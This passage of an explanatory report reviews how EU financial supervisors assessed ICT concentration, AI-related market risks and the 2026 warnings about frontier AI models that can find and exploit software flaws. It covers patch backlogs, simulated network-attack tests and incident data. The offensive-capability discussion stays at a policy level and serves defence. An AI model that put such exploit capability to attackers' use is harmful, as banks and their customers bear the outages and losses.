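Cybersecurity incidents made up 10% of the total and system failures 51%, though firms could choose more than one type. A third of the attacks were attempts to flood systems with traffic, the same method that had disrupted Dutch banks in 2013. The ESAs read the low share of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that defences work. The EBA's questionnaire results are consistent with this, as the share of banks with at least one successful attack that led to a major incident fell from 35% to 28% between two rounds. But fewer successful attacks could also mean that attackers tried less often, and the ESAs warned firms to keep pace with "highly capable AI-driven tools".

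The incident data cannot yet show how many failures came from the designated providers. The ESAs plan to link incident reports to the contract registers, which would show how often a provider's failures affect its customers.

### Does oversight make concentration less dangerous?

Oversight does not itself reduce concentration. When the ESAs published their list, the number of banks that depended on the 19 providers did not change. Designation could even attract customers if bank boards see a supplier under EU oversight as the safe choice. One argument for oversight is that a large provider may be more reliable than the small ones that would replace it, and inspections could make it more reliable still.

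The example of the eleven banks suggests how much more reliable a shared supplier would have to become. If the supplier shared by four banks fails on one day in 1,000, the system is in trouble on that day, because it can withstand the loss of only two banks. If each of the four instead had its own supplier that failed on one day in 100, each bank would have ten times as many outages. But three or more of the four would fail together on only about one day in 250,000, provided the failures were independent. Oversight that halved the shared supplier's failures would still leave the system in trouble on one day in 2,000, far more often than with separate suppliers.

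On these numbers, spreading the banks across suppliers protects the system much more than oversight does. But this assumes that the suppliers fail independently. If all four rent computers from the same cloud company, or run the same security software, one fault can still stop them all. Moving to new suppliers is also expensive and can itself cause outages. Overseers can also press providers to restore service faster, which the calculation leaves out. If payments resume by noon, the banks may still have time to settle before the evening.

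Firms cannot quickly reduce their dependence on a few technology providers, so overseeing those providers is sensible, but it is a weak substitute for having alternatives. DORA requires firms to consider alternatives and to plan how they would leave a provider, but it does not limit how many firms may depend on the same one.

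## Artificial intelligence in the 2026 reports

Artificial intelligence had a single bullet point in the spring 2024 slides. In the update of 27 March 2026, the ESAs linked it to overpriced shares, withdrawals from investment funds, dependence on a few suppliers, the use of AI models in markets, and cyber-attacks. These risks work in different ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

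### Five dangers in the spring update

Enthusiasm about AI had helped push share prices to record highs. The Joint Committee of the ESAs feared a sudden fall, because many portfolios were concentrated in US technology companies and investors had seemed complacent in late 2025. War could trigger such a fall by cutting AI companies off from supplies or infrastructure. Funds that let investors withdraw at short notice would then have to sell shares while prices were dropping. In November the ECB was still worried and wrote that valuations depended on very ambitious earnings expectations. It thought banks could suffer through their links with other financial firms even if they had no material exposure to AI-related assets.

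The danger to private credit had already begun to materialise. In the first quarter of 2026, investors in several large US funds that lend to private companies asked to withdraw more than the funds' rules allowed. If a fund limits withdrawals to 5% of its value each quarter and investors ask for 10%, it can pay each of them half of what they asked for, or it can borrow or sell loans to pay more. The ESAs linked the withdrawals to small investors' worries about AI. Many of the funds had lent to companies that sell software subscriptions, and these companies may struggle to repay if their customers switch to AI.

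The ESAs thought EU institutions' exposure to US private credit was limited. All private credit, broadly defined, made up about 5.8% of EU insurers' assets and 4.4% of workplace pension funds' assets. If an insurer with the average share lost a tenth of its private credit, it would lose about 0.6% of its total assets, a setback that would rarely cause an insurer to fail.

These two risks partly offset each other, because AI shares would fall if the technology disappointed, while the software companies would suffer if it succeeded. But frightened investors might sell both at once.

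The ESAs wrote much less about the other three dangers. They mentioned that reliance on a few AI and cloud providers could disrupt market infrastructure, and that developing and using AI creates vulnerabilities to cyber-attack. They also advised firms and authorities to plan for "risks from rapid integration of AI models in financial markets", without explaining how the harm would arise. It could arise if many firms used similar models that reacted to the same news by selling the same assets.

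Apart from the passages on private credit, most of this material comes under the heading of geopolitical risk. That heading suits a supplier in a country at war or an attack by a hostile state better than it suits a flaw in widely used software, which a criminal can exploit in peacetime. None of the update's charts measures cyber incidents or the use of AI. Its two indices of geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty are based on media reports, so they would rise if newspapers wrote more about an unchanged threat.

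### The ESRB's warning on frontier AI

In April 2026, a month after the spring update, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos only to selected organisations. Mythos could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI also restricted access to a model with similar abilities.

The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes how quickly AI models' cyber abilities had grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, and the newest models of mid-2026 completed all of it on the same budget. This is strong evidence of ability, though a real bank's security staff might notice the intruder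 and cut off access. The ESRB acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited, but found the available evidence consistent.

The ESRB adopted a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The warning defines frontier AI models as general-purpose models advanced enough to materially affect cyber-attack or defence.

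The argument is mainly about time. Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the company about 90 days to write a fix, called a patch, before they make the flaw public. Attackers used to need days or weeks to build a working tool to exploit a flaw, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. These models also find more flaws, so banks must install more patches in less time.

Suppose a bank can test and install ten critical patches a week and normally receives five. If 30 arrive every week for four weeks, 80 are still waiting at the end. Even if the flow then returns to normal, the bank needs another 16 weeks to catch up. With shorter tests it might install 20 a week, which would leave a backlog of 40 that it could clear in under three weeks. But by then it would have installed more than 130 barely tested patches, any of which could stop its payments.

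Frontier AI can therefore cause outages even at banks that no attacker reaches, much as the faulty security update did in July 2024.

The ESRB expects attackers to benefit sooner than defenders, because banks must keep services running, test changes and wait for their suppliers. Small institutions will find it harder to adapt than large ones, since part of the cost of tools and specialists is the same for both. A small institution with weak defences can also endanger the firms connected to it.

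Europe's access to the models is another concern. According to the ESRB, the first organisations to receive them were mostly American. Some EU institutions gained access later, though not in every member state, and Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls. This weakens the ESAs' 2025 advice to use AI for defence, because European banks can use the tools they can buy but cannot count on having the best ones when they need them.

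The ESRB is less clear about how long the danger will last. In the preamble it warns of a possible "permanent increase" in systemic cyber risk, but in the main text it describes a transitional period, with the benefits for defenders arriving gradually over the next few years. Both could be true if risk rises sharply and later settles above its old level, but the ESRB does not say it expects this. The difference matters for spending because a bank can get through a bad year with overtime and consultants, while a lasting increase requires new systems.

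### What the ESAs asked for in July

The ESAs (2026) supported the warning on the day of its publication. They urged firms to adapt their defences and invited supervisors to take the new threat into account. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) gave more detail on 31 July.

The ESAs grouped their suggestions under prevention, detection and management. For prevention, they want firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems, retire old ones, limit who has access to what, and install urgent patches faster, automatically where they can. Detection should become continuous where possible, because a yearly test may miss a flaw that attackers find and use within hours. Management includes preparing for several systems to fail at once, whereas many existing plans assume a single failure.

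Some of this advice dates from 2014 and 2015. For example, the ESAs again asked for tolerance limits, this time covering both a firm's own use of frontier AI and its indirect exposure to it. The main change is how quickly they expect action.

The ESAs recognised that automatic patching creates risks, and suggested automated tests and a way to undo a bad patch. They also wanted firms to work towards patching backup systems automatically, while making sure that backups do not share the risks of the main systems. These aims can conflict, because a bank that patches both systems at once could lose both to one faulty update, but if it waits a week to patch the backup, attackers have an extra week to exploit the flaw there. The ESAs left the choice of timing to firms.

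The ESAs said supervisors should make sure that boards take the threat seriously, prepare response plans and pay for better defences. As overseers of the critical technology providers, the ESAs had also asked relevant providers how they were managing the new risks, and expected to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations.

The statement has little force of its own. The ESAs described the measures in its annex as illustrative examples, not new requirements, and told firms to take account of their size and risk. This is reasonable for a small pension fund, but it makes it hard for a supervisor to show that a firm has ignored the advice. The ECB was firmer with the large banks it supervises. It asked them for a comprehensive action plan by 31 October 2026, as the ESRB noted in its warning, and told them to fix known IT weaknesses without delay.

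On 10 September ESMA published its own analysis of frontier AI and systemic cyber risk. It put the analysis in its chapter on market infrastructure and services rather than the one on financial innovation, which suggests that it saw the models mainly as a threat to the systems that markets run on.

### The autumn update

By autumn, the ESAs no longer treated technology mainly as a geopolitical risk. The ESAs (2026) named external dependencies, emerging technologies and private credit as the key vulnerabilities of the EU financial system. *Eba-Eiopa-Esma*, a news agency report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor from 23 September, gives the fullest account of their reasoning on technology. Markets had held up well, with shares reaching record levels despite tensions in the Middle East, and the large correction that the ESAs had feared in spring had not happened.

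The ESAs found that EU finance still depended heavily on IT providers and payment systems from outside the EU. Non-EU firms also handled much of the clearing, credit rating and repo business (short-term cash borrowing in which a firm sells securities and agrees to buy them back). This dependence exposes EU institutions to foreign rules and to political events the EU does not control.

Losing some of these services would harm firms sooner than losing others. If a payment system fails, some banks may be short of cash by the evening, as in the example of the eleven banks. A bank that can no longer borrow through repo may have a day or so to find another lender. The loss of a rating agency would probably take longer to cause harm, because existing ratings would stay useful for a while. Supervisors therefore need to know which foreign services firms depend on and how long firms could manage without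 each one.

The ESAs also warned that advanced AI could make attacks more powerful and harder to contain, because attackers could find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed. The ESRB made a similar argument. Heavy reliance on a few non-EU providers adds to the danger.

Insurers face the threat in two ways, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor also reports. Attackers can hit their own systems, and insurers that sell cyber policies must pay when attackers hit their customers. If an insurer has 1,000 such policies, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a given year, it expects to pay €10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if 300 of the customers use the same software and an attacker exploits a flaw in it, the insurer could owe €300 million at once. The insurer could not see this risk in its records of ordinary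 years, because the loss depends on what the customers have in common.

The ESAs called for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit. The July statement sets out concrete measures firms can take against AI-assisted attacks.

### Testing the warnings against incident data

Official concern kept growing after the autumn update. In November, ECB President Christine Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats the biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026). In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by large technology companies.

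The ECB had published two relevant studies in mid-November. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) considers the use of AI by financial firms and in the wider economy. In its overview of the same review, the ECB warned that share prices could fall if news about the pace or form of AI adoption disappointed investors. In spring, the ESAs had instead been concerned about the operational risks of firms adopting AI too quickly.

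*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, by Wendelborn and three ECB colleagues (2026), is the study that bears most directly on the cyber warnings. Its incident data are less alarming than the warnings. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, and most major incidents had limited impact. No cyber incident had yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system.

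The ECB found that about one in five incidents at euro-area banks began with a third party. The industry site CeFPro Connect reports that the ESAs' share for 2025 was higher, at nearly a third. The ESAs counted insurers, payment firms and others across the whole EU, while the ECB looked only at euro-area banks over a longer period, so the two figures don't show an improvement.

These data are evidence against the claim that AI-assisted attacks were already causing widespread damage. They are much weaker evidence about the future, partly because they cover 21 months and Mythos appeared only in the sixteenth. Chinese models, which users can often download and modify, matched Mythos on simpler cyber tests about four months later, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Attackers without access to Mythos could therefore have used comparable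 models for only about the last two months of the data. Even then, only the most advanced models could handle the harder tests.

A record without systemic incidents also does not show that the risk is small. If the chance of one were 10% a year, which few people would call small, ten years would still pass without any about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The low share of attacks may also partly reflect defences that depended on having weeks to install a patch, and these may work less well if that time disappears.

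A longer record of attacks would also be inconclusive. The ECB's study also uses a database of publicly reported attacks that are political or involve critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals block a victim's systems and demand money. Its organisers widened the criteria for inclusion in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

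But if past incidents are a poor guide to the new risk, they cannot rule out a small increase or a large one. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year on EU financial firms and 1%, or ten, succeed. If AI multiplies the attempts by five and doubles the success rate, 100 succeed. If attempts rise just as much but better defences halve the success rate, 25 succeed. The ESRB did not quantify either change in its warning or assign likelihoods to the scenarios in its accompanying note.

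One attack on software that several banks share can do more harm than many separate attacks, so counting successful attacks is not enough to measure systemic risk.

There are still good reasons to expect an increase. The models' abilities have improved quickly, and similar models have become cheaper and easier to obtain. Walker also reports that the ECB found IT weaknesses at 92% of the lenders it reviewed. However, large technology providers may have early access to the best models and the expertise to protect their customers with them. The ECB recognises this benefit in its study, so concentration may make a failure less likely, although it also makes one more dangerous.

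The July advice to keep working backups and a complete inventory of systems is worth following however large the risk turns out to be, because both also help after accidental failures, which are far more common than attacks. Faster patching is a harder decision because it can prevent break-ins but leaves less time for testing, which can lead to more outages. To decide how much testing to give up, a bank needs at least a rough estimate of how likely an attack is.
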